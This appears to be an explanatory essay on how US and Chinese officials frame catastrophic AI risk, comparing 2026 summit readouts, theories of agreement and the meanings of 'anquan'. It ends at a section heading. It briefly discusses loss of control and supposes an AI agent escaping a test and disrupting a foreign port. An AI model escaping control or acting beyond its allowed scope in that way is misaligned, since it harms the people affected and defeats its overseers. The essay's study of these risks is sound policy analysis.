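# How arguments about catastrophic AI risk are framed in Chinese, American and other diplomacy, and which framings have led to agreement

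## The argument about catastrophic AI risk, the parties to it, and what counts as agreement

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm of similar scale. Researchers had argued about it for decades before governments made it a subject of diplomacy in November 2023, when Britain invited about thirty governments, including those of the United States and China, to a summit at Bletchley Park. In 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in person. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counted better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings.

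American and Chinese officials describe catastrophic AI risk in different terms, and those terms affect how they respond. Framing means presenting a risk so that one cause, one harm and one remedy stand out. Zhang (2026), in *中美AI合作有何新空间*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a highly autonomous AI system that sets off a cyber incident across a border. Officials could treat the incident as a technical failure, a crime or an act of state. Those who see a failure will want the system repaired, those who see a crime will look for a culprit, and those who see an act of state may retaliate.

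Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, while most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people.

### The argument in five premises

Reduced to its steps, the argument for worrying together runs as follows.

1. AI systems will become very capable, more so than people at many tasks that matter.
2. Such a system may pursue aims that differ from ours, or people may misuse it.
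3. Once things have gone wrong, people may be unable to put them right.
4. The harm would cross borders.
5. Rival states therefore share an interest in preventing it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Either problem can occur without the other. A misaligned chatbot that gives bad advice is a nuisance, but its owner can switch it off. A self-copying program that does exactly what the criminal who released it wanted is aligned with its user, but it may be impossible to stop.

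The fifth premise is really the conclusion, and it follows from the other four only with two more assumptions. The first is that prevention requires both sides, because one careless laboratory anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that each government fears the catastrophe more than falling behind. A government that thinks its own lead is the best protection can accept premises 1 to 4 and still refuse to cooperate.

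Neither government disputes premise 1; the disagreement is over what it implies. Trump has repeatedly said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *China and the US are competing for AI dominance*, 2026), and has played down calls from American technology leaders to slow development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, has been starker. He was reported in June as saying that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026), and by September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). In this version of the argument, the overwhelming danger is the rival's lead, and the remedy is speed. In Beijing's version, the danger is an American monopoly protected by export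 controls on chips.

Premise 2 has two parts, one about misuse and one about a system with wrong aims of its own. Both governments accept the first. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should jointly guard against the abuse of AI, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models in the hands of cyberattackers. The second part is much harder to find in official speech. In the published accounts of the September and November talks, neither president mentioned what aims an AI system might have. Chinese experts come closer to it. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Associated Press that China was paying growing attention to loss of control and to the safety of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps.

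Researchers state premise 3 as a prediction that the failure may be irreversible, but political leaders turn it into a norm that humans ought to stay in charge. Xi used the phrase "always under human control" in Washington, and Bessent spoke before the Shenzhen meeting of keeping human judgment in command. A person can firmly hold the norm and still think the prediction far-fetched. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) set Xi's call for safeguards beside Trump's resistance to curbs, which suggests that the norm by itself commits leaders to little. The prediction's public defenders are mostly in the AI companies. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) cited a post in which an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade at 10 per cent. Analysts who spoke to the broadcaster disagreed about how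 likely such an outcome is.

Premise 4 is the easiest to accept. Zhang points out that people everywhere can download open models, and that software flaws, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological dangers also cross borders. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, readily talks about "avoiding shared risks".

Both governments endorse the conclusion that they share an interest, but each doubts that the other means it. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run China Daily, accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in one essay for both an AI slowdown and continued limits on Chinese AI, China's foreign ministry called the warnings about China "fearmongering". Kratsios wants dialogue but says it must not drift towards global governance.

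These are tendencies of governments at a particular moment. The American position in 2026 is largely Bessent's, and an earlier administration signed the 2023 and 2024 statements. Chinese scholars go further than Chinese ministries.

### Who takes part

In China, Xi and the Communist Party leadership set the line, and ministries carry it into their own fields. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, with talks between Beijing and Washington alongside, as its spokesperson Guo Jiakun explained in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The commerce ministry has a more practical role. It announced in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ("First"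 here means first under the trade mechanism, since officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.)

The American arrangement is similar. Bessent's Treasury conducts the talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and Kratsios, at the White House, sets out the limits. The Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips, and it tightened those controls again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Economic officials on both sides have therefore handled a subject that scientists describe as a threat to human survival, and this affects which concessions they can trade.

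AI companies are parties in their own right, because they build the systems and usually know first when something fails. Their interests are mixed. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI announced in September that they would slow down, but Amodei warned at the same time that Chinese firms might pull ahead. OpenAI also called for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. Altman and several other technology executives then attended the White House dinner for Xi.

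Other governments host summits, sign declarations and would bear the consequences. Zhang argues that most of them care less about choosing between American and Chinese technology than about getting AI at a reasonable price, protecting their data and having a say in the rules. Some of the initiative comes from below the national level. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested that California could move first while federal cooperation stays slow. Scientists supply most of the argument, and they can speak plainly partly because they have no power to commit a state.

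### Dialogues, readouts and joint statements

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks involve officials, Track II talks involve outside experts such as academics and retired officials, and Track 1.5 talks include both groups. Unofficial talks let people test an idea without binding a government to it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that the Chinese side had shown real interest in discussing the sharing of information about AI and cyber incidents with American experts, though nobody in such a conversation can promise that the information will be shared.

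Official talks can produce joint statements, whose wording both governments have agreed to, and readouts, in which each government publishes its own account of the meeting and chooses what to include. Comparing the two governments' readouts is therefore one of the better ways to find where their agreement ends.

The Washington meeting of September 2026 illustrates the method. Each government published a list of results, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China through Xinhua in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The wording on AI is nearly the same in both, including the phrase about exchanging views on "risks and benefits", so negotiators very probably settled it together. The two differences are the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The American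 list, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), promises an "SI Dialogue" with the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese list promises an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in" November.

### Five levels of agreement

"Agreement" can mean anything from one party adopting another's term to the dismantling of missiles, so the table divides it into five levels. The right-hand column applies these levels to a case unrelated to AI, the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972. Warships of the two navies had been shadowing one another at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days.

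| Level | What it takes | Incidents at sea, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared term | Both parties use the same word | Both navies spoke of "incidents" |
| Matching statement | Both publicly affirm the same thing | Both governments signed one text |
| Shared definition | Both would sort cases the same way | The text defined "ship", "aircraft" and "formation" and listed forbidden acts, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks |
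| Working body or channel | People meet or pass messages, and go on doing so | Naval attachés exchanged information, and delegations met every year |
| Changed conduct that outsiders can check | A party does something different, and others can see it | Dangerous encounters became less frequent |

Conduct improved, but not completely. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s, yet in 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The navies had also failed to agree on a minimum distance between ships. They did have a list of acts that any officer on a bridge could recognise, and a means of complaining about them.

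None of this required the two states to agree about communism or about who had started the harassment. They also did not go through the levels in order, and AI diplomacy may not either. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without publishing a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give. Yuyuan Tantian, on the Chinese side, made the same point and asked for a common understanding of "major risk" before anything more ambitious.

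A promised channel also counts as less agreement than a working one. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still proposing what the two governments should discuss next, and the magazine said only that the next round was due that month.

The naval comparison is weakest in the last row of the table, on conduct that outsiders can check. Outsiders cannot see into an AI laboratory the way sailors could see how close the other ship came, so changed conduct is harder both to prove and to fake convincingly.

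### Why a shared phrase proves little

According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to call the technology "super intelligence". On its face, this is agreement at the lowest level, a shared term. But when a reporter asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, without saying that China had adopted it (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*). Two months later, in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" and Trump of "super intelligence". It is more likely that China was being courteous about the American term than that it had been persuaded to use it.

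A phrase is evidence that a government believes an argument only if an unconvinced government would have been less likely to use it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government accepts the case for catastrophic risk. A convinced government would endorse a sentence about human control nine times in ten, and an unconvinced one seven times in ten, since the sentence is vague and commits it to nothing. By Bayes' rule, the endorsement raises the estimate to about 24 per cent. If the government instead admits foreign inspectors to its laboratories, which a convinced one might do half the time and an unconvinced one only one time in twenty, the estimate rises from 20 to about 71 per cent. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two results is why scholars look for a costly signal, an act that a party would be unlikely to take if it did not mean what it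 says.

Even a substantial agreement may owe little to how the risk was framed, because governments' interests can be enough to produce it. A government that thinks premise 3 is science fiction still has reason to want a hotline, because an accident that looks like an attack could start a crisis. Bessent gave a similar reason in November, saying that the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported plans to share methods for testing models.

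Governments also respond to events. In the month of the Washington summit, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest and the heads of two leading companies announced slowdowns. With that much alarm at home, the White House had reason to announce something about AI regardless of what Chinese diplomats said.

Bargaining may also help explain the AI dialogue. The AI item was seventh of eight on China's September list, between cooperation against narcotics and the lease of two giant pandas. The list also included tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars of trade, and an AI dialogue may have been easy to add to such a package. It did not bring relief from chip controls, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named among the main strains on the relationship after Shenzhen. But Sun thinks it would be a mistake to treat the whole safety debate as geopolitical competition, and the attention that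 Chinese researchers give to loss of control is hard to explain as a trade tactic.

Framing deserves credit for an agreement only where governments accepted under one description what they had refused under another, or where one description repeatedly led to commitments and another that served much the same interests did not.

### Timeline, 2023–2026

- **1–2 November 2023:** The United States, China and 26 other countries, with the European Union, endorse a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park.
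- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **16 November 2024:** Joe Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **10–11 February 2025:** China signs the declaration of the Paris AI summit; the United States and Britain decline.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, the first of their three meetings by November.
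- **20 September 2026:** Bessent proposes a notification mechanism for AI incidents to He Lifeng in New York.
- **24–25 September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Bessent afterwards reports an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI.

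## How rival governments agree on words without sharing values

Two governments can endorse the same sentence for different reasons (overlapping consensus), without giving reasons (incompletely theorised agreement), or while interpreting it differently (constructive ambiguity). These terms come from political theory and diplomacy. The three kinds of agreement fail under different kinds of pressure, though they are often confused.

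### Three ways to agree

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" in a 1987 article and then in *Political Liberalism* (1993) to explain how a free society could hold together when its citizens have incompatible religions and philosophies. He argued that each group can endorse the same basic terms of cooperation as morally right, for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and a follower of John Stuart Mill might support it because people find the truth by arguing. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps only as long as it cannot do better. His example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims.

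Incompletely theorised agreement is less demanding. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1995 to describe people agreeing on a result and leaving out the reasons for it because they disagree about them. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species whether they believe we have duties to nature or think an obscure plant may yield a medicine. In 1948, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights similarly dropped the words "by nature" from its first article, with the support of the Chinese delegate P. C. Chang, and so avoided having to settle where human reason and conscience come from.

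"Constructive ambiguity," a phrase diplomats usually credit to Henry Kissinger, means deliberately choosing wording that each side can read in its own way. Parties who use it have not agreed even on the result.

Two governments could agree in different ways that people must be able to switch off any advanced AI system. They have an overlapping consensus if both think the rule is morally right, but one holds it because individuals have a right to govern themselves and the other because a state owes its people protection. Their agreement is incompletely theorised if they require an off switch in certain systems and never discuss why. It relies on constructive ambiguity if the negotiators chose the word "people" knowing that one government takes it to mean the company that runs the system and the other takes it to mean the state.

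Sceptics say that an overlapping consensus between rivals is only a modus vivendi, which the stronger party will abandon once that serves its interests. Rawls replied that a truce can turn into a consensus. Catholics and Protestants in Europe first tolerated each other because neither could win, and later generations came to think toleration was right. The test is whether a party keeps the terms after power has shifted in its favour, and nobody has yet seen Washington or Beijing do so on AI. Rawls was also writing about fellow citizens, and he argued at length that liberal and non-liberal societies could endorse common principles only later, in *The Law of Peoples* (1999).

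The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Sunstein that lawyers cannot avoid theory for long, because a new case may always call an old result into question, and only reasons can show how the two fit together. Sunstein answers that people can argue about theory when a case forces them to. Until then, not discussing it saves time and spares each side from telling the other that its deepest beliefs are wrong.

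Constructive ambiguity draws the harshest criticism because it can postpone a dispute to a worse time. In November 2002 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to warn Iraq of "serious consequences" if it failed to disarm. The United States and France interpreted the resolution differently, and their disagreement was still unresolved four months later, when governments had to decide whether it justified war. Defenders reply that disputes are sometimes easier to settle later, and that some never need to be settled.

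### Cooperation on AI across cultures

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and three colleagues from British and Chinese institutions applied this thinking to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which deals with cooperation between East Asia and both Europe and North America. They argued that most people underestimate how much distrust comes from misunderstanding rather than from real conflicts of value. One of their examples was Western coverage of China's social credit system, which often described a patchwork of separate schemes as a single score for every citizen.

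They argued that countries could still cooperate where their values conflict, because countries do not need common standards in every area of AI and can sometimes agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the principle behind it. They therefore proposed modest steps: translating key documents, exchanging researchers, and working out which issues need agreement.

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, warned in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that words such as "fairness" attract wide support partly because they hide political disagreements, which return when an engineer has to build something. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea in 2021 to researchers worried about present harms and researchers worried about distant ones, two groups that want different things from AI policy but are not rival governments.

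Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi made a more direct challenge in *Global AI Governance* (2024), which traced the difficulty of cooperation to competition between states and international institutions that work poorly. If they are right, better translation has limited value, since two governments may understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things. The two accounts can apply to different clauses in the same agreement, and the September 2026 texts contain an example of each.

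### "Acknowledges" in 1979

The best-known precedent between the United States and China is the joint communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. In the English version of its most difficult sentence, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. An American official can read this to mean that Washington has heard Beijing's view.

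Where the English text of the 1979 communiqué has "acknowledges", the Chinese has 承认 (*chengren*), which can mean "acknowledge" or "admit" but is also the ordinary diplomatic verb for "recognise". The Chinese text uses the same verb where the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, so it has one verb for both the weaker and the stronger English terms. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the Chinese translators had rendered "acknowledges" with the weaker 认识到 (*renshidao*), roughly "is aware". The Chinese wording therefore moved towards Beijing's position between 1972 and 1979, while the English verb did not change.

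At a Senate hearing in February 1979, Senator Jacob Javits raised the discrepancy between the English and Chinese texts. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher answered that the US government regarded the English text as binding and "acknowledges" as the word that counted. The Chinese government has continued to cite the communiqué as an American commitment to the Chinese view.

By most measures the ambiguity succeeded. The two countries opened embassies, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act that April to keep up unofficial ties with the island. Arms sales to Taiwan led to a further communiqué in 1982, and the two governments still argue over them. But the sentence on Taiwan's status did not require the two governments to do anything together, and no official has ever had to decide within the hour whether an event falls under "acknowledges".

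### One dialogue, two names

After the September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese governments each published a list of results, but they issued no joint communiqué. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House list at length. Xinhua carried China's official English version, which also appeared on the website of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese wording below comes from *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the version published by the state broadcaster CCTV.

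| | White House | China, in English | China, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published (Beijing time, 26 September) | 11:29 | 21:51 | By 16:06 |
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 同意建立中美人工智能对话 (agree to establish a China–US AI dialogue) |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 (risks and benefits related to AI) |
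| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 将于今年11月举行 (will take place this November) |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 (communication channel for AI incidents) |
| Agreement on the name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item | No such item |

Most of the differences are small. "By November" allows an earlier meeting and "in November" does not, but Yonhap read even the American wording as a reference to the Shenzhen summit. The White House described the dialogue as already founded, while Beijing described an agreement to found it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the foreign ministry had announced in May that the two presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental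 dialogue on AI* (2026), and officials had held a first round before Xi reached Washington.

The two governments' English texts used different names, and the publication times help to explain why. The White House posted its text at 11:29 p.m. in Washington on 25 September, which was late morning on the 26th in Beijing. Caixin had the Chinese list online that afternoon. By 19:51 the foreign ministry had answered a question about the new American term, as the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026) reported. Xinhua released the English list two hours later, with "AI" throughout. Chinese officials therefore knew the new English term by then and still used the old one. Unlike the 1979 difference, which was between two languages, this one was between two English texts, so a translator could not have resolved it.

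The ministry's answer also suggests that the two presidents had not settled on a name. Its spokesperson expressed respect for the American 提法 (*tifa*), or "formulation", a term with particular weight in Chinese politics. Michael Schoenhals, in *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), described how the Communist Party's leadership decides which formulations officials may use, so respecting someone else's formulation is far from adopting it. The spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that the parties could talk further to "seek consensus", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

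According to Yonhap, Trump finds "super intelligence" much more accurate because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. His reason for the change had little to do with risk. By adopting the word, Beijing would have endorsed an American president's branding without conceding anything about how dangerous the technology is, so it had little reason to object, though also little to gain from agreeing.

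The two sides disagreed openly about the name and neither pressed the point, so it is not a case of constructive ambiguity, which needs common wording that each side can read differently. A better example is the pledge, in both lists, to build relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026), a report from Chinese state radio, Diao Daming of Renmin University explained that respect covers each country's social system, path of development and core interests. That would rule out much American criticism of China. The White House left respect out of the headline of its own fact sheet, "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China", and kept two words that the administration has attached to its tariff policy since February 2025.

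The dialogue itself comes closest to Sunstein's idea, because both governments want it for reasons that contradict each other. Guo Yan's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Economic Daily, presented the talks as a way for the two powers to serve the whole world by helping to build rules for global governance. Stan reported that Kratsios accepted the talks but rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Officials can exchange views for years without settling whether the talks should contribute to global rules, but they would have to settle it if China proposed taking the results to the United Nations.

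Neither list is evidence of an overlapping consensus, in which each government would regard the terms as right by its own values and keep them even after becoming the stronger side. An exchange of views commits governments to too little to test either condition.

### What counts as an incident

As long as the White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, an "SI incident" and an "AI incident" are the same thing, and a line in a glossary is enough to resolve the mismatch. But an engineer at a company, or an official in a later administration who inherits the text without Trump's explanation, might take the term in the researchers' narrower sense. They would then not count an ordinary AI agent breaking into a foreign hospital's network as an SI incident.

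The larger problem is that "incident" still has no published definition. American negotiators had proposed alerts for events that count as national security threats, according to Stan. Guo Yan, writing about AI risk in general, listed disinformation, leaks of personal data and algorithmic discrimination alongside malicious use. A Chinese official with that list in mind could use the channel in good faith to complain about a faked video, and an American counterpart might see this as a waste of an emergency line. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which would make a shared definition even harder to write. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

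A missing warning could be more dangerous than an unwanted one. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and disrupts the scheduling software of a Chinese port. Chinese officials at first see a 30 per cent chance that the disruption was deliberate. They believe Washington would warn them after 80 per cent of accidents, but after only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. If no warning comes, then by Bayes' rule their estimate that the disruption was deliberate should rise to about 67 per cent.

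Suppose that the American officials never thought the channel covered a port's software. They would have kept silent whether the disruption was an accident or an attack, so their silence carried no information. The estimate should have stayed at 30 per cent, and the port would have been safer without the channel. The figures are invented, but the problem is general. When a warning channel exists, each side learns to draw conclusions from silence, and those conclusions will be wrong if the two sides expect warnings of different things.

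Xinhua reported that the two armed forces had separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an AI-guided drone strayed across a boundary, one side might wait for contact through the AI channel while the other called a military commander.

Governments can settle what their terms cover without agreeing on what to call the technology or why it is dangerous, usually by working through cases. At an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than thirty Chinese and American participants, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, discussed specific scenarios to understand each other's vocabulary for loss of control and to sort AI risks into tiers. This account comes from *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by CISS, the Tsinghua University centre whose director also took part. Officials could do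 the same with "incident". Each side would mark a set of invented cases as reportable or not, and they would then compare answers. An annex listing the cases on which they agreed would give duty officers something to apply, and each government could keep using its own name for the technology.

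## Safety and security in Chinese and American usage

In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents, and "security" means protection from people who intend harm. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. Nyman, a scholar of Chinese security politics, points out that it can also mean stability. In everyday speech, it often has to do with crime. In an official document, *anquan* may describe a mine that does not collapse, a network that keeps hackers out, a ruling party that faces no serious challenge or a country that can defend its borders.

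The noun before *anquan* usually tells Chinese readers whether it means safety or security. *Shipin anquan* (食品安全) means that food is safe to eat, while *liangshi anquan* (粮食安全) means that the country has enough grain. "Artificial intelligence" is a newer noun, and *anquan* does not yet have such a definite meaning after it. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* are about as broad as *anquan*.

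One paragraph of a Chinese Communist Party decision from July 2024 uses *anquan* seven times, and the official English translation renders it as both "safety" and "security."

| Chinese | Official English | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| 公共安全 | "public security" | Emergencies that threaten the public |
| 大安全 | "overall safety" | Large emergencies of any kind |
| 安全生产 | "workplace safety" | Industrial accidents |
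| 食品药品安全 | "food and drug safety" | Contaminated food, faulty medicines |
| 生物安全 | "biosafety and biosecurity" | Epidemics, laboratory leaks, biological attacks |
| 网络安全 | "cybersecurity" | Hacking and network failures |
| 人工智能安全 | "safety of artificial intelligence" | No example in the text |

The translators used both "safety" and "security" for biology, because English-speaking specialists distinguish leaks from deliberate misuse. They used only "safety" for AI, although the item just before it is cybersecurity.

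DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy then run by the think tank New America, by contrast translated the same phrase as "AI security" in *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019). *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, uses both "Cybersecurity" and "Safety" in one title, where the Chinese repeats *anquan*. When 17 Chinese companies signed an AI *anquan* pledge in December 2024, their English version used "AI safety and security", according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't show which is meant. An increase in Chinese documents about "AI safety" in English may therefore reflect changes in translators' word choices as well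 as in Beijing's views.

### Holistic national security

Xi announced the doctrine of "holistic national security" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014. He listed eleven kinds of security, including military, economic, ecological and nuclear, and called political security the foundation. Political security means above all that the Communist Party stays in power.

In *Security*, a Decoding China dictionary entry, Hellström argues that China's whole security doctrine ultimately protects the Party. The entry cites Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law, which defines security as the relative absence of threats to a list that starts with the state's power to govern and also includes sovereignty, territorial integrity, the welfare of the people and sustainable development. The definition covers more than the Party's survival, but it uses the same term for ordinary public safety and regime survival, and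 lists the regime first.

The doctrine both helps and hinders officials who worry about catastrophic AI risk. They can raise the danger of a runaway system as a national security matter without having to found a new field of policy. But the doctrine also covers almost every other worry about AI, including online dissent, dependence on American chips and even slow progress. Sheehan quotes a long-standing Party phrase, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which an opponent of any slowdown can use.

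### Which sense the Chinese texts support

Party leaders promised "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the July 2024 decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting usually held every five years to set economic and social policy. The promise appears in the chapter on national security, in a paragraph about disasters and public emergencies. Sheehan inferred that the leaders meant large threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics. He was fairly confident that they did not mean political content, because they dealt with generative AI elsewhere, in a paragraph on governing cyberspace in the chapter on culture.

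The placement is better evidence of the term's meaning than the commentary that followed. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which would not normally be called disasters. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for keeping general-purpose large models under control. The context supports reading the term mainly as public safety, but it does not point to any particular catastrophe.

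In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people. It was the first on the subject since 2018, according to the translators' note in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi asked for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI would be 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). Chinese leaders had used that formula for years, and Sheehan thought they had usually meant national security and China's own control over the technology. In Xi's 2025 sentence, however, the formula appears beside terms from disaster management. The Third Plenum had used very similar terms for biological dangers, so 安全 more likely means "safety" here.

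The older sense remained in use. The Chinese text in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the translation library of the Washington think tank CSIS, also contains 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable"), applied to chips and basic software. There "controllable" means that no foreign supplier can cut China off. The speech therefore uses the same Chinese word for people's control over a machine and for China's control over its supplies. An official study guide to the Third Plenum, translated in CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, explicitly ties the *anquan* of supply chains to independent control of their key links.

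The Politburo held a separate session on online speech in November 2025. Xi seemed to regard AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet, according to the summary in CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). This is another reason not to read the April speech as mainly about censorship.

The newest national plan, for 2026–2030, is harder to classify. It mentions AI 30 times, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter AI Safety in China. The planners adopted Xi's language of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and they wanted risk management throughout the life of an AI system. Yet the only specific risks they named were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. They also called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. Chinese regulators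 originally used such assessments to keep politically sensitive and otherwise harmful content off recommendation services.

The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) highlights a passage in the draft plan on safe AI in government institutions, at a time when the state increasingly uses AI for social governance and domestic security. The passage uses *anquan* in its widest administrative sense. The plan contains much more about AI safety than the 2024 decision, but it is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe because its examples are so ordinary.

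Xi was more direct in his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, quotes him as urging measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate, so it selects favourable statements, though the words are Xi's. In the English version, he then speaks of strengthening "the line of security" and preventing malicious use. An American safety researcher might expect "safety" in a passage about loss of control, but here "security" covers both system failure and malicious use.

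China still has no comprehensive AI law to settle the matter. In 2025 its legislators added AI safety provisions to the Cybersecurity Law, a setting that favours the security sense. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) said in July that the country intended to legislate faster. A news digest, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), described plans in November for standards that would address the possibility of AI escaping human control, but gave no timetable.

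Alex Colville of the China Media Project doubts that Chinese and foreign ideas of safety are converging. He points to a national standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 "safety and security" risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 pledge had contributed to the standard, and Colville concludes that the pledge probably puts political security first too.

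That inference is shaky, because a company may filter political speech because the regulator requires it and test for dangerous behaviour because its engineers are worried. Colville's point about enforcement is stronger. Companies must file a chatbot with the internet regulator and meet its standards before they can legally launch it in China. The passages about disasters and emergencies, by contrast, mostly instruct officials to build systems that do not yet exist. Even the content rules may be looser in practice, since CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* found it unclear how far companies rushing to release new models would follow them.

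### The American retreat from "safety"

Chinese officials used the same word for a wider range of dangers, while American officials changed both their wording and which dangers they were willing to name in public.

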